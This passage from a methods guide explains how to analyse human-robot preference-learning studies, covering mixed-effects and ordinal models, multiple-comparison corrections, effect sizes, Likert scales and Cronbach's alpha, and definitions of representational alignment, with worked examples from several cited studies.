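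With three or more methods, a repeated-measures ANOVA tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain, after setting aside general differences between people. The table-setting study, *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, reports F(2,200) = 3.62, p = 0.029 for the regret that participants removed. The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom. The 2 is the number of methods minus one, and the 200 is 2 × (101 − 1), so the test included 101 people. For final alignment, the study reports F(1.87,187.5) = 4.59, p = 0.013. These degrees of freedom are fractional because of the Greenhouse–Geisser correction, which lowers both values when the differences between some pairs of methods vary more across people than the differences between other pairs. A significant ANOVA doesn't show which methods differ, so the researchers followed it with two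 planned paired t-tests.

When each person simply picks the robot they prefer, an exact binomial test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if everyone had tossed a coin. If 9 of 12 people pick robot A:

p = 2 × (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.15

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways in which 9, 10, 11 and 12 people out of 12 can pick A, and 4,096 is the number of possible outcomes. Chance could easily produce this result, even though three-quarters of participants sounds like a clear majority. If 10 of the 12 had picked A, p would be 0.04.

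A binomial test works only with one choice per person. In Basu and colleagues' driving study, 74% of choices favoured the proposed method. Treating the 100 choices as independent would give p < 0.00001, but they came from only ten students. A simple remedy is to calculate the percentage of each student's choices that favoured the method and test whether the average exceeds 50%.

### Modelling every answer

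Averaging each person's answers discards some information. Someone with five test answers counts as much as someone with 50, and the average doesn't account for some queries being harder than others. ANOVA on percentages can also give impossible results. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of visual perception, gives the example of a 90% average whose confidence interval runs from 65% to 115%.

A logistic mixed-effects model avoids these problems. It uses every answer but still takes account of who gave it. If P is the probability that the learned reward predicts an answer correctly, the model is:

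log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × method + u(person) + v(person) × method + w(query)

The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, so the model never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1. "Method" is 0 for the old method and 1 for the new one. β₀ sets the accuracy of the old method for a typical person and query, and β₁ is the typical benefit of the new method. These are called fixed effects. The rest are random effects, which the model assumes vary around zero:

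- u(person), the random intercept, makes a person easier or harder to predict under both methods.
- v(person), the random slope, makes the new method more or less helpful for that person.
- w(query) makes a query easier or harder for everyone.

Suppose β₀ is 1.10 and β₁ is 0.41. For a query of average difficulty, the model then gives these accuracies:

| Person | u | v | Old method | New method |
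|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | 0 | 75% | 82% |
| Consistent, but the new method doesn't suit them | 0.5 | −0.6 | 83% | 80% |
| Inconsistent, and the new method helps a lot | −0.7 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |

The software estimates β₀, β₁ and how widely u, v and w vary, then tests whether β₁ could plausibly be zero. When the data are repeated choices between two robots, as in the driving study, the model has no "method" term, and β₀ itself shows whether people prefer one robot.

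Researchers often include the random intercept but forget the random slope. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the problem with a manufacturer that tests two recipes on seven cats over 28 days. Some cats eat more of everything, which an intercept captures. But a cat may also happen to like one recipe, and it will keep eating more of that recipe however many meals it is served. A model without slopes treats each of those meals as further evidence that cats in general like the recipe. Barr and colleagues' simulations showed that in within-subjects designs, such models can produce false positives at a "catastrophically high" rate.

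Leaving out per-person slopes can hide differences between people. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) analysed 6,178 choices that 608 people made between a three-minute chat and an alternative of varying length. The length affected some people's choices much more than others', and adding a per-person slope for it improved the model's fit (p < 0.001). The model with only intercepts estimated zero variation between people, which would have suggested that everyone chose alike.

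Researchers disagree about how many random effects to include. Barr and colleagues recommend including every one that the design allows. If all participants answer the same queries and the researchers score each query under both methods, that includes a slope for queries as well as for people. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) agree that leaving out slopes can raise the rate of false positives, but argue that the fullest model can reduce statistical power. Barr and colleagues found this loss of power to be small in their own simulations. For a robot study, it makes sense to keep each person's slope for the method being tested, because it is needed to generalise the result beyond the participants. If the software can't fit the full model, the slope for queries is a better one to drop.

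Ten people are also too few to estimate the spread of slopes well, so the model's p-value can be too small. A paired t-test on each person's accuracy is a useful check, and if the two tests lead to different conclusions, the paper should report both.

Fitting a separate model to each person is riskier. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), two participants chose the same option on every trial, so there was no variation in their choices to fit individual models to. Excluding such people would remove the most decisive participants. A mixed-effects model can include them because it combines their answers with everyone else's.

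Studies with many participants can also use generalised estimating equations, as *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) did to analyse which of two kinds of movement people preferred. This method estimates an average effect across people and adjusts the standard error for repeated answers from the same person. It does not describe how individuals differ, and the adjustment is unreliable with only a dozen people.

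### Correcting for several comparisons

When a study tests all three pairs among three methods, Holm's correction controls the chance of making any false positive. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/3, the second with 0.05/2 and the third with 0.05, stopping at the first failure. Suppose the p-values are 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040:

| p | Threshold | Result |
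|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.017 | Significant |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | Not significant, so stop |
| 0.040 | 0.050 | Not significant, because the previous one failed |

Without correction, all three would have counted as significant. The Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/3, gives the same result here as Holm's correction, but Holm's never gives fewer significant results and sometimes gives more.

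The researcher also has to decide which tests to correct together. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing language models, corrects across every comparison, so users can't limit the correction to the ones they want to report. The table-setting study corrected its two comparisons separately for each of its two measures, and three of the four results were significant. The uncorrected p-values, calculated backwards from the published values, were about 0.003, 0.018, 0.019 and 0.476. Correcting all four together would have raised the two middle values to about 0.054, leaving one significant result.

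Correcting the two measures separately is reasonable if they support different claims. If either one alone would be accepted as proof that the method works, the stricter correction across both is more appropriate. Researchers can avoid the problem by naming a single main measure in advance.

### Effect sizes, intervals and claims of equality

The most useful number to report is usually the difference in the original units, such as 5 percentage points of accuracy, with a confidence interval, because a p-value doesn't show how large the difference is.

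Standardised effect sizes help when the units mean little to readers, but there are several kinds. In the earlier example with ten people, dividing the average gain of 0.05 by the standard deviation of people's scores, 0.06, gives d = 0.83. Dividing it by the standard deviation of people's gains, 0.038, gives d_z = 1.32. Both are correct, but a reader who mistakes d_z for d will think the method raised people's scores much more than it did.

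The table-setting study reports that final alignment was higher when the robot chose what to show by considering what participants had missed than when it showed nothing (d_z = 0.30). If the gains were normally distributed, about 62% of people would have taught the robot better when it chose what to show this way, and 38% worse. With 101 participants, the corrected p-value was 0.006, so the evidence for an effect is good, but the effect is small, as the paper says.

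Logistic models give odds ratios, which are also easy to misread. A β₁ of 0.41 means that the new method multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by 1.5. That raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, from 75% to 82%, or from 95% to 97%. *Mirror symmetry and aging* uses a convention that counts an odds ratio of 1.68 as small, yet the smaller ratio of 1.5 removes over a quarter of the robot's errors when accuracy starts at 75%. It is better to convert the odds ratio to percentages so that readers can judge the size of the effect.

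For measures without a simple formula, researchers can get an interval by resampling. They draw ten people at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, recalculate the result, and do this thousands of times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. They draw each person with all their answers, because drawing single answers would wrongly treat one person's answers as independent. With only ten people, these intervals tend to be somewhat too narrow.

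Intervals are especially important when a result isn't significant. If 9 of 12 people prefer a robot, the interval for the true share runs from 43% to 95%, so the result is compatible with indifference and also with nearly everyone preferring that robot. In the table-setting study, two ways of choosing what to show did not differ significantly in how much regret participants removed. The estimated d_z was 0.07, with an interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.3, which includes effects as large as the ones the study found significant.

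Researchers often treat a non-significant difference as evidence that two conditions are equal. Bobu and colleagues described accuracy for people left out of embedding training as "almost indistinguishable" from accuracy for people who were included, but did not test whether the two were close enough to count as equal. Dennler and colleagues found no significant difference in ease of use between CMA-ES-IG and information gain, and concluded that clear differences between options are the main reason ranking is easy. But the two methods differed by 0.37 points, more than half the significant gap of 0.63 between CMA-ES-IG and plain CMA-ES, and only 14 people took part.

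To show that two methods are about equal, researchers must decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter. An equivalence test at the 5% level then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. Suppose ten people score 0.01 higher on average with one method, with a standard error of 0.012. The 90% interval runs from −0.012 to 0.032, so the methods are equivalent within a margin of 0.05 but not within 0.03. A non-inferiority test is one-sided and checks only that a new method isn't worse by more than the margin. Dennler and colleagues used one in their simulations, with a margin of 0.03, and could have used one in their user study too.

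*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its equivalence limits in advance and also runs its whole analysis on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A robot study could run the same check with two random embeddings. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between them, something is wrong with the analysis.

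### When pooling people hides opposed preferences

All these methods estimate an average, which may not describe any of the participants. Suppose half of them want the mug carried high above the table and half want it low. If each person compares a robot that carries it high with one that carries it low, the votes will split evenly, as they would if nobody had a preference. Having each participant repeat the comparison on different scenes would show which is true, because only indifferent people would switch between robots.

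Training one reward function on everyone's answers causes a similar problem. Suppose seven of ten people want the mug low and three want it high, and each answers according to that preference 90% of the time. A single reward function would learn to keep the mug low:

| Reward functions | Accuracy for the seven | Accuracy for the three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 90% | 10% | 66% |
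| One for each group | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The robot works well for seven people and does the opposite of what the other three want, but an average of 66% might make the method look noisy and partly successful. De Heuvel and colleagues trained one reward function per display on the answers of all 31 participants, so if some people wanted the robot to pass closer and others wanted it farther away, their answers would have partly cancelled out.

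The opposite approach, training one reward function per person, leaves very little data for each function. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise called PREC, which sorts people into a few groups and trains one reward function per group. PREC assigns each person to the group whose reward function best explains their answers, retrains each function on the answers of the group's updated members, and repeats these steps. Answers from people outside the group also get a small weight in training, so that the reward function for a group of two or three people doesn't learn those people's mistakes.

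Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots. Thirty simulated users each labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. Each user gave different weights to three qualities of movement, such as stability, regularity and energy use. They then measured how well the resulting behaviour suited each user and summarised the scores in three ways: the average, the average for the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls sharply if anyone's score is very low. For the ten people in the mug example, using accuracy as the measure of satisfaction, one shared reward function would give 0.66, 0.10 and 0.47 respectively. If everyone had 66% accuracy, all three would be 0.66.

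With three or five groups, PREC scored higher on all three measures than either a single shared reward function or one per user, and this largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. For one of the walking robots, replacing the shared representation and the small cross-group weight with simpler versions lowered the average score from 0.58 to 0.48, but lowered the worst-off users' score from 0.48 to 0.19, a much larger drop than the average alone would suggest.

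PREC pools everyone's data to learn the representation, but only similar people's labels to learn rewards. Bobu and colleagues used a similar split. Pooling everyone's data is safer for the representation than for rewards, because the cook and the owner of the favourite mug both notice the mug's height even though they disagree about how high it should be.

Groups found in the data need to be tested on answers that weren't used to form them, because adding groups almost always improves the fit to the original answers. A study with ten participants can hardly support more than two groups, but it can still report each person's score under each method, which would immediately reveal the three people in the mug example.

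Kim and colleagues have not yet tested PREC with real people, and their simulated users' preferences were easier to reconcile than those of the cook and the owner. No simulated user gave any quality a negative weight, so none wanted, for example, a less stable robot. They disagreed only about how much each quality mattered.

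## Analysing questionnaire ratings

Most studies use a questionnaire to collect participants' opinions of the robot. Participants read a statement such as "The robot learned what I wanted" and mark how strongly they agree, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each statement is called a Likert item, after Rensis Likert, who introduced this kind of question in 1932. A Likert scale is a set of items about one attitude, and the researcher adds up or averages their scores.

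Researchers often call a single item with seven answer options a "seven-point Likert scale", but a Likert scale combines several items. *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) explains that this difference matters because one answer contains a lot of measurement error, which tends to average out over several. For example, if each answer equals a person's true opinion plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the average of four answers has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A single item also covers only one side of an attitude. Someone may trust a robot not to drop a mug but not trust it to keep the mug away from a laptop. If the questionnaire has only one statement about trust, they have to decide which of these to rate.

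### What 110 papers did with their ratings

Schrum and colleagues examined 110 papers from the field's main conference, the International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction, that were published between 2016 and 2019 and used Likert-type questionnaires. Only three used scales that were both properly designed and properly tested.

| Problem | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did not confirm the assumptions of their statistical tests | 56% |
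| Used too few items, reported no reliability check, or described the scale unclearly | 37% |
| Called a single item a Likert scale | 29% |
| Ran t-tests, ANOVAs or similar on single items without checking for skew | 21% |
| Tested several items for one hypothesis without correcting for it | 11% |

Some of these faults are more serious than others. Using the wrong name for an item doesn't change a result, and a paper that never mentions checking for normality may still have used a suitable test. Missing corrections are more worrying, because when the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction to the papers that lacked one, an average of 40% of each paper's results were no longer significant. They stress that their review doesn't refute any paper's conclusions, and they admit to having made similar mistakes.

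In a 2023 follow-up, *Concerning Trends in Likert Scale Usage in Human-Robot Interaction*, Schrum and other colleagues extended the survey to 2020 and found that 4 of 144 papers met the standard.

The 2020 paper recommends at least four items for a complex attitude such as trust, and five to nine answer options per item. Fewer than five options make answers imprecise, and more than about ten add effort for little extra precision. The questionnaire should have no more than 40 items, because people get careless after several minutes. A single item can be enough for something simple, such as how much a person likes a particular movement.

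Schrum and colleagues leave it to researchers to decide whether to include a neutral option and whether to mix positive and negative statements. A neutral option lets people say that they have no opinion, but it also gives them an easy way to avoid thinking. Mixing positive and negative statements counteracts people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. Schrum and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of people agreed with a statement and 60% also agreed with its opposite. But negative statements can confuse people, and rejecting one isn't always the same as accepting its positive counterpart. Researchers who include negative statements have to reverse those scores before adding up the ratings, so that a 2 on a seven-point item becomes a 6.

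### Cronbach's alpha

The usual reliability check is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a scale's items rise and fall together across people:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. Suppose five people rate four statements about how well a robot learned:

| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
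|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 28 |

The items' variances add up to 9, so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 9/28), or 0.90. If the items had been unrelated, the variance of the total would have been about 9 and alpha about 0. Researchers usually accept an alpha of 0.7 or more.

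A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures one thing. Suppose four items concern the robot's behaviour and four concern the buttons on the screen. Items within each group correlate at 0.8, but items in different groups don't correlate at all. Alpha for all eight is still 0.81, although adding them together makes no sense. Alpha also rises with the number of items. If every pair of items correlates at 0.3, alpha is 0.46 with two items, 0.63 with four and 0.77 with eight. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that vary together, can reveal such problems, but it needs far more people than most robot-teaching studies have.

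Repeating an item in different words also produces a high alpha. Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey (2024), in *PECAN*, asked people whether personalising a robot's movement with an interface was easy and whether it was challenging. Alpha was 0.89 for this pair and ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for their other scales, which also paired statements with their opposites. These values show that participants read the statements carefully and answered consistently, but not that the scales cover everything that makes an interface easy to use.

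Alpha is also imprecise in small studies. With a two-item scale and 12 people, an estimate of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.9.

### Grades for published scales

Schrum and colleagues advise researchers to use an established scale where one exists. Saad, Roesler and colleagues built the HRI Scale Database, described in a 2026 paper, to help researchers choose one. A panel of experts checks the paper behind each scale against 13 criteria for how its developers designed and tested it, and the scale's grade is the percentage of criteria met. The *Human Robot Interaction Stress Scale (HRISS)* (2025), for example, has a grade of 62%. It lost points on the criteria for having ten participants per initial item and for running a factor analysis or something similar.

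Popular scales don't always score well in the HRI Scale Database. Of the three that Schrum and colleagues had recommended, the Robotic Social Attributes Scale scores 85%, but the Trust Perception Scale scores 31% and the System Usability Scale 23%. The NASA-TLX, which many robot-teaching studies use to measure workload, scores 38%.

A low grade isn't a reason to reject a scale. The database's developers explain in *Why didn't my scale get a 100% rating?* that a scale loses a point for each analysis its paper didn't report, even if someone did that analysis later. They grade each paper separately, so a 2021 paper on one measure of trust gets 62% and a 2022 paper on the measure's second version gets 23%.

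The criteria also suit some questionnaires better than others. The six NASA-TLX items measure different burdens, which need not rise and fall together. Merker and colleagues, for example, found a clear difference in physical demand but not in overall workload. Reporting the six items separately, with a correction for multiple tests, is more informative than showing that they have a high alpha.

### Can researchers average ordered answers?

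Answers to a Likert item are ordinal, meaning they have an order but the steps between them may not be equal. Suppose four people rate two robots from 1 to 5. Robot A gets 4, 4, 4 and 4, and robot B gets 5, 5, 3 and 3. Both average 4. But if people see the step from 4 ("agree") to 5 ("strongly agree") as twice as big as the step from 3 ("neutral") to 4, B is better on average, and if they see it as half as big, A is better. *Appraisal of Statistical Practices in HRI* describes this objection to parametric tests such as the t-test, which treat the steps as equal.

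Defenders of parametric tests reply that this rarely matters. Schrum and colleagues cite a well-known study that found that the F test used in ANOVA is reliable even for single items, if they have enough answer options. Critics say the study didn't properly consider how the shape of the data affects a test's power. In other simulations, ANOVA worked for symmetric answers but not for skewed ones, and t-tests on single items gave too many false positives with 5 to 15 participants. Many robot-teaching studies are this size.

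Researchers disagree less about full scales, because sums of several items behave much more like ordinary measurements. Schrum and colleagues therefore advise against testing single items at all. For full scales, they accept parametric tests when the tests' assumptions hold and otherwise prefer rank-based tests.

Rank-based tests don't entirely avoid assumptions about the distances between ratings. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences between each person's two ratings, so it assumes that going from 3 to 5 is a bigger change than going from 6 to 7. In a small sample, passing a normality check is weak evidence that the data are normal. With a dozen people and a scale of four or more items, a paired t-test on each person's average across the items is usually reasonable, and researchers can also run a rank-based test to see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of test.

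### A model for ordered answers

Researchers who want to analyse single items, or every answer instead of averages, can use a cumulative link mixed model. It extends the logistic mixed-effects model from right-or-wrong answers to ordered ones:

1. The model assumes that each person's opinion is a point on a continuous line, which nobody can observe directly.
2. Thresholds divide the line into answers. Five options need four thresholds, and someone whose opinion falls between the second and third thresholds answers 3.
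3. The method, the person and the movement on the screen each shift the opinion up or down.
4. The software finds the thresholds and shifts that make the recorded answers most probable.

The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, so the model never assumes that the steps between answers are equal. The probability of an answer at or below option k is:

P(answer ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(threshold k − shift)))

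Suppose the thresholds are −2, −1, 0.5 and 2, and a new method shifts opinions by 1. For a typical person, the model predicts these answers:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 12% | 15% | 35% | 26% | 12% |
| New method | 5% | 7% | 26% | 35% | 27% |

The share of people who answer 4 or 5 rises from 38% to 62%. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds of answering above any threshold by exp(1), or about 2.7. The standard model assumes this multiplier is the same at every threshold. It also assumes everyone has the same thresholds apart from an overall shift, which is wrong for people who use only the ends of the scale.

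Zhang and colleagues used these models in their study of 32 people working with two robots. Participants gave three ratings per task of how well they and one of the robots understood each other, and one rating per task of how much effort communication took. A single model could account for differences between the groups and between the two tasks, and for each person giving several ratings.

Their results also show that such models can give unreliable effect sizes in small studies. The odds ratio for a robot that misread requests was about 46,000. Zhang and colleagues explain that ratings in the two conditions hardly overlapped. When ratings overlap so little, the data show the direction of the effect but can't determine its size.

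Some standard errors in their model of people's own communication effort are implausibly small. The estimated effect of a robot confirming what it had understood was 1.200, with a standard error of 0.002 and p < 0.001. Three other effects in the model also had standard errors of exactly 0.002, while the rest were between 0.8 and 1.9. Sixteen people per group are too few to estimate an effect on a five-point rating that precisely, so the software probably miscalculated these errors. With a standard error of 1.6, like that for misread requests, p would be about 0.45. Refitting the model with a different algorithm or fewer terms would be a good check.

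### 1,092 ratings of a robot's handwriting

An August 2026 study shows why a model needs separate terms for people and for the things they rate. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026) had 22 people trace letters on a touchscreen and trained a simulated robot arm on the recordings. Another 21 people, in a different country, then watched the arm write all 26 letters in upper and lower case. They rated each of the 52 characters by moving a slider between "original font" and "human writing", and the researchers converted its position to a score from 0 to 100. The paper calls this a continuous Likert scale, but it is a single rating.

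The 1,092 ratings averaged 71.5, with a standard deviation of 22.6, and 81% were above the midpoint of 50. The paper reports these pooled figures without a mixed model. If the ratings were independent, the average would have a margin of error of 1.3 points. But one participant's ratings averaged 50 and another's averaged 96, so much of the variation comes from how each person used the slider. A suitable model for these scores is:

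rating = overall average + person + character + remaining variation

The published ranges allow a rough estimate of each part. If 21 people's averages are roughly normally distributed and range from 50 to 96, their standard deviation is about 12. The characters' averages ranged from 57 for a capital F to 84 for a small o, which suggests a standard deviation of about 6. After subtracting the part of each that comes from the remaining variation, the estimates are:

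| Source of variation | Standard deviation (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 12 | 28% |
| Character | 4 | 3% |
| Remaining variation | 19 | 69% |

With these estimates, the margin of error for the overall average is nearly 6 points, over four times the margin calculated from the pooled data. The 1,092 ratings provide about as much information about the average as 68 independent ones. The average is still clearly above 50, so the study's main result holds.

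The person term also accounts for how generously each person rates. A score of 80 is low from someone who averages 96 but high from someone who averages 50. In this study everyone rated every letter, so generous raters didn't give any letter an advantage. If each person had rated only some of the letters, one could have come first because it happened to get generous raters.

The character term matters when comparing groups of characters. Capitals averaged 72.0 and small letters 71.0. Including the term raises the standard error of this difference from about 1.2 points to about 1.6, because a few badly drawn letters could lower either group's average. The difference is well within chance either way. The term also helps avoid overinterpreting the ranking of letters, because with this much remaining variation, the averages of 52 equally human-like characters would still range over about 18 points.

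Kenan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control condition in which the robot followed a pre-programmed path, and no statistical model can supply that missing comparison. Without ratings of the plain font and of real human recordings, it is unclear whether 71.5 is close to what human writing would get, or whether viewers would rate almost any moving pen above 50.

### FLEX's twelve participants

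In the October 2026 study of FLEX, a system that uses typed corrections to edit a robot's list of features, 12 people rated FLEX and two simpler systems. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports ratings on five dimensions, each measured with two or three seven-point items. FLEX had the highest average on all five. The table shows the p-values from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests after Holm's correction. The paper gives no p-value for the comparisons marked "not significant".

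| Dimension | FLEX against adding features only | FLEX against removing features only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the person meant | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| Task performance | 0.035 | Not significant |
| Leaving the rest of the task unchanged | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| Ease of use | Not significant | Not significant |
| Working with the person | Not significant | Not significant |

Four of the ten comparisons were significant. The other six were not, including one with p = 0.074 that the paper describes as marginally better.

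The researchers probably corrected for the three comparisons within each dimension separately, because their strongest result, p = 0.006, is too low for a correction across all 15 comparisons. With 12 people, the smallest p-value this test can give is 0.0005, so correcting across all 15 could not have produced anything below 0.007. If they did correct separately, only the strongest result could remain significant after the correction across all 15. The evidence that participants felt FLEX understood them better than the system that could only add features is therefore fairly good, and the evidence for the other advantages is weaker.

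The scales have fewer than the recommended four items, and the paper reports no alpha for them. It does publish every statement, and these show a problem that alpha would not have revealed. The two items for ease of use were "The robot required minimal corrections" and "I had to keep correcting the robot". Both are about how quickly the robot learned, not how easy it was to type a correction, and every participant went through five rounds of correction with every system. The lack of a significant difference on this scale therefore reveals little about how easy the systems were to use.

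### Behaviour, interface or effort?

After someone teaches a robot, their rating on any questionnaire item can reflect the robot's behaviour, the interface and the effort they spent, regardless of what the item is meant to measure. In the FLEX study, participants could judge task performance clearly because they saw the robot's current movement alongside the movement they were supposed to teach. But some of the simpler systems made the arm move erratically, which is why the study used a simulation, and an alarming movement could lower a person's ratings on all five scales. Similarly, high averages on all five may reflect five separate findings or one good overall impression. Reporting how strongly the scales correlate would help readers distinguish between these explanations.

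Nemlekar and colleagues' studies suggest how much the experience of teaching can matter. They compared two ways of giving a simulated car an assigned driving style. In one, people clicked on a map of styles that the program had learned. In the other, they answered preference queries. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they would prefer to use each method. The researchers then repeated the comparison with ten new people, who first practised with each method for ten minutes.

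| Average preference rating | Clicking on a map | Answering queries | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without practice | 5.6 | 4.9 | Not significant |
| With practice | 5.7 | 2.1 | < 0.01 |

In the first study, participants had to bring the car within a set tolerance of the same target speed and distance with both methods. The car therefore ended up behaving similarly, so the ratings mostly reflect participants' experience of using each method. Some participants liked queries because they could "just observe and then decide".

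In the second study, the rating for clicking hardly changed, but the rating for queries fell by more than half. People may have learned through practice how quickly they could reach a style by clicking. But the task was also different, with four target styles per person instead of one and at most ten attempts at each. Some participants ran out of attempts with queries, so they may have rated queries lower partly because the car never reached the target style.

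To separate these influences, researchers can ask about behaviour, interface and effort on different scales. They can also have participants rate the final movements after teaching, in random order and without knowing which method produced each one. People who didn't teach the robot can rate the movements too, as in the handwriting study, where the raters didn't know that the robot had learned from people. These outside raters can judge qualities such as smoothness without being influenced by the effort of teaching, but they can't tell whether the robot does what its teacher wanted.

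Even then, a rating may cover more than one thing. Kenan and colleagues told their raters to consider both the arm's motion and the finished letter. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants later rated the influence of stroke position at 3.7 on average and that of motion speed at 2.8. The score of 71.5 may therefore reflect the letters on the whiteboard more than the robot's motion.

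## What the results can and cannot show about the robot's representation

Ratings, choices and accuracy scores are evidence about what a robot does. Some studies also use them to support the claim that the robot represents the task as people do. The argument is roughly that an embedding trained on people's answers to questions must contain what people pay attention to, because a simple model could predict height and distance from it and the robot learned people's preferences more accurately.

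The conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it, and how much stronger depends on what it would mean for a robot to represent a task as people do.

### Two definitions of alignment

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues start from two lists of numbers. A person watching a movement forms a list of the things that matter to them, φ_H, and the robot computes its own list, φ_R, from its sensors. Their measure of alignment is:

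alignment = −(smallest possible sum of ‖F · φ_R − φ_H‖²) − λ × (length of φ_R)

F is a table of weights that turns the robot's list into an estimate of the person's list. The sum covers every situation the robot and the person might observe, and it is small when the robot's list contains everything the person cares about. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises long lists because they are more likely to contain irrelevant quantities. F must be linear because the person's list should be easy to recover from the robot's. A complicated function might extract height from raw camera images, but the robot would need a great many labelled examples to learn it.

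Take the four mug trajectories used earlier, with heights of 1, 3, 2 and 1 dm and distances from the laptop of 4, 3, 1 and 2.5 dm. If a person represents them by height and distance, and λ is 0.1, four possible robots score as follows:

| What the robot computes | Recovery error | Penalty for length | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and distance | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Their sum and their difference | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
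| Height, distance and the side of the table where the movement ends | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Distance only | 5.5 | 0.1 | −5.6 |

The second robot does as well as the first because the average of its two numbers is the height. The fourth has the shortest list but can't recover the height.

The researcher chooses λ. Bobu and colleagues set it to 0.0001 when they applied their measure to data from earlier experiments. At that value, the measure subtracts 0.0006 for an embedding of six numbers, and would subtract 0.2 for the 2,037 raw numbers that describe a movement of SIRL's simulated arm. A different value could change whether a long, complete representation counts as better aligned than a short one that misses something.

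Tian and colleagues instead define alignment by triplets. For any three videos, a representation determines whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. A person and a robot are aligned to the extent that their representations match on this comparison across all triplets.

The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a robot stores distance in decimetres but height in metres. Multiplying its height by 10 recovers the person's, so by the first definition its alignment is as high as a two-number list allows. But its squared distances between trajectories are very different from those of a person who gives both features equal weight:

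| Pair | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| B and D | 4.25 | 0.29 |
| A and B | 5.00 | 1.04 |

The person would judge trajectories A and D the most alike, while in the robot's representation B and D are the most alike. Of the three comparisons, the two agree only that B is closer to D than to A.

Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, give a similar example. One system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another does the reverse. The two systems appear identical under regression but very dissimilar under a comparison of distances. They advise researchers to use several measures and check whether the conclusion holds across them.

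Which definition is better depends on what the robot does with its representation. SIRL trains a second network on top of the embedding, and with enough answers that network can learn to give height more weight. Tian and colleagues compute the reward directly from the distance between the robot's behaviour and a video of preferred behaviour, so wrong distances produce a wrong reward.

### Nobody can observe the person's representation

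Both definitions compare the robot's representation with a person's, which researchers can't see. Tian and colleagues say their version of the problem can't be solved exactly, because the form of the person's representation is unavailable and there are infinitely many triplets. Even a fixed set of 10,000 trajectories contains about 167 billion triplets, while SIRL's participants answered 1,000 queries. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no practical solution to their formula.

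Studies substitute the researchers' list of features for the person's representation. Bobu and colleagues did this in their reanalysis, where the "human" representation was the set of features used in the simulated tasks. Embeddings trained on enough human input were better aligned with those features than raw input was, but embeddings trained on too little did badly. The substitution is harmless in a simulation because the simulated person uses exactly those features.

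SIRL's user study measured how well a linear model could predict height and distance from the laptop using the robot's embedding. Real people may not care about exactly those two features. If a participant also cared about the tilt of the mug, the measure couldn't show whether the embedding contained tilt. The embedding also scored higher for containing height, even if the participant paid no attention to it.

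### What perfect answers would leave open

Suppose people never made a mistake and the researchers' list was correct. Their answers still wouldn't determine the embedding.

A similarity answer depends only on which distances in the embedding are larger than others. Rotating, mirroring or evenly enlarging the entire embedding leaves every such comparison the same. Replacing height and distance with their sum and difference changes the embedding in this way, so the robot that computes the sum and difference would answer every similarity query exactly as the robot that computes height and distance would. Researchers therefore can't assume that the first number in an embedding means height, or anything else a person could name. A linear prediction of height is unaffected because it can combine the numbers as needed.

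Answers that only rank similarities also give little information about how large the differences are. Suppose three movements carry the mug at 1, 2 and 4 dm, and an embedding places them at 1, 2 and 11. Both arrangements make the first two movements the most alike and the first and third the least alike. Queries about movements in between would narrow down the gaps. The triplet loss does use the size of differences, because it requires a margin between near and far trajectories, but the researchers choose that margin.

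Preference answers depend only on differences in reward, so the robot can learn from them that one way of carrying a mug is better than another, but not whether either is worth doing. If both options in each query show the same table, the robot also can't learn about any effect of the table that adds equally to both rewards, because that effect cancels out.

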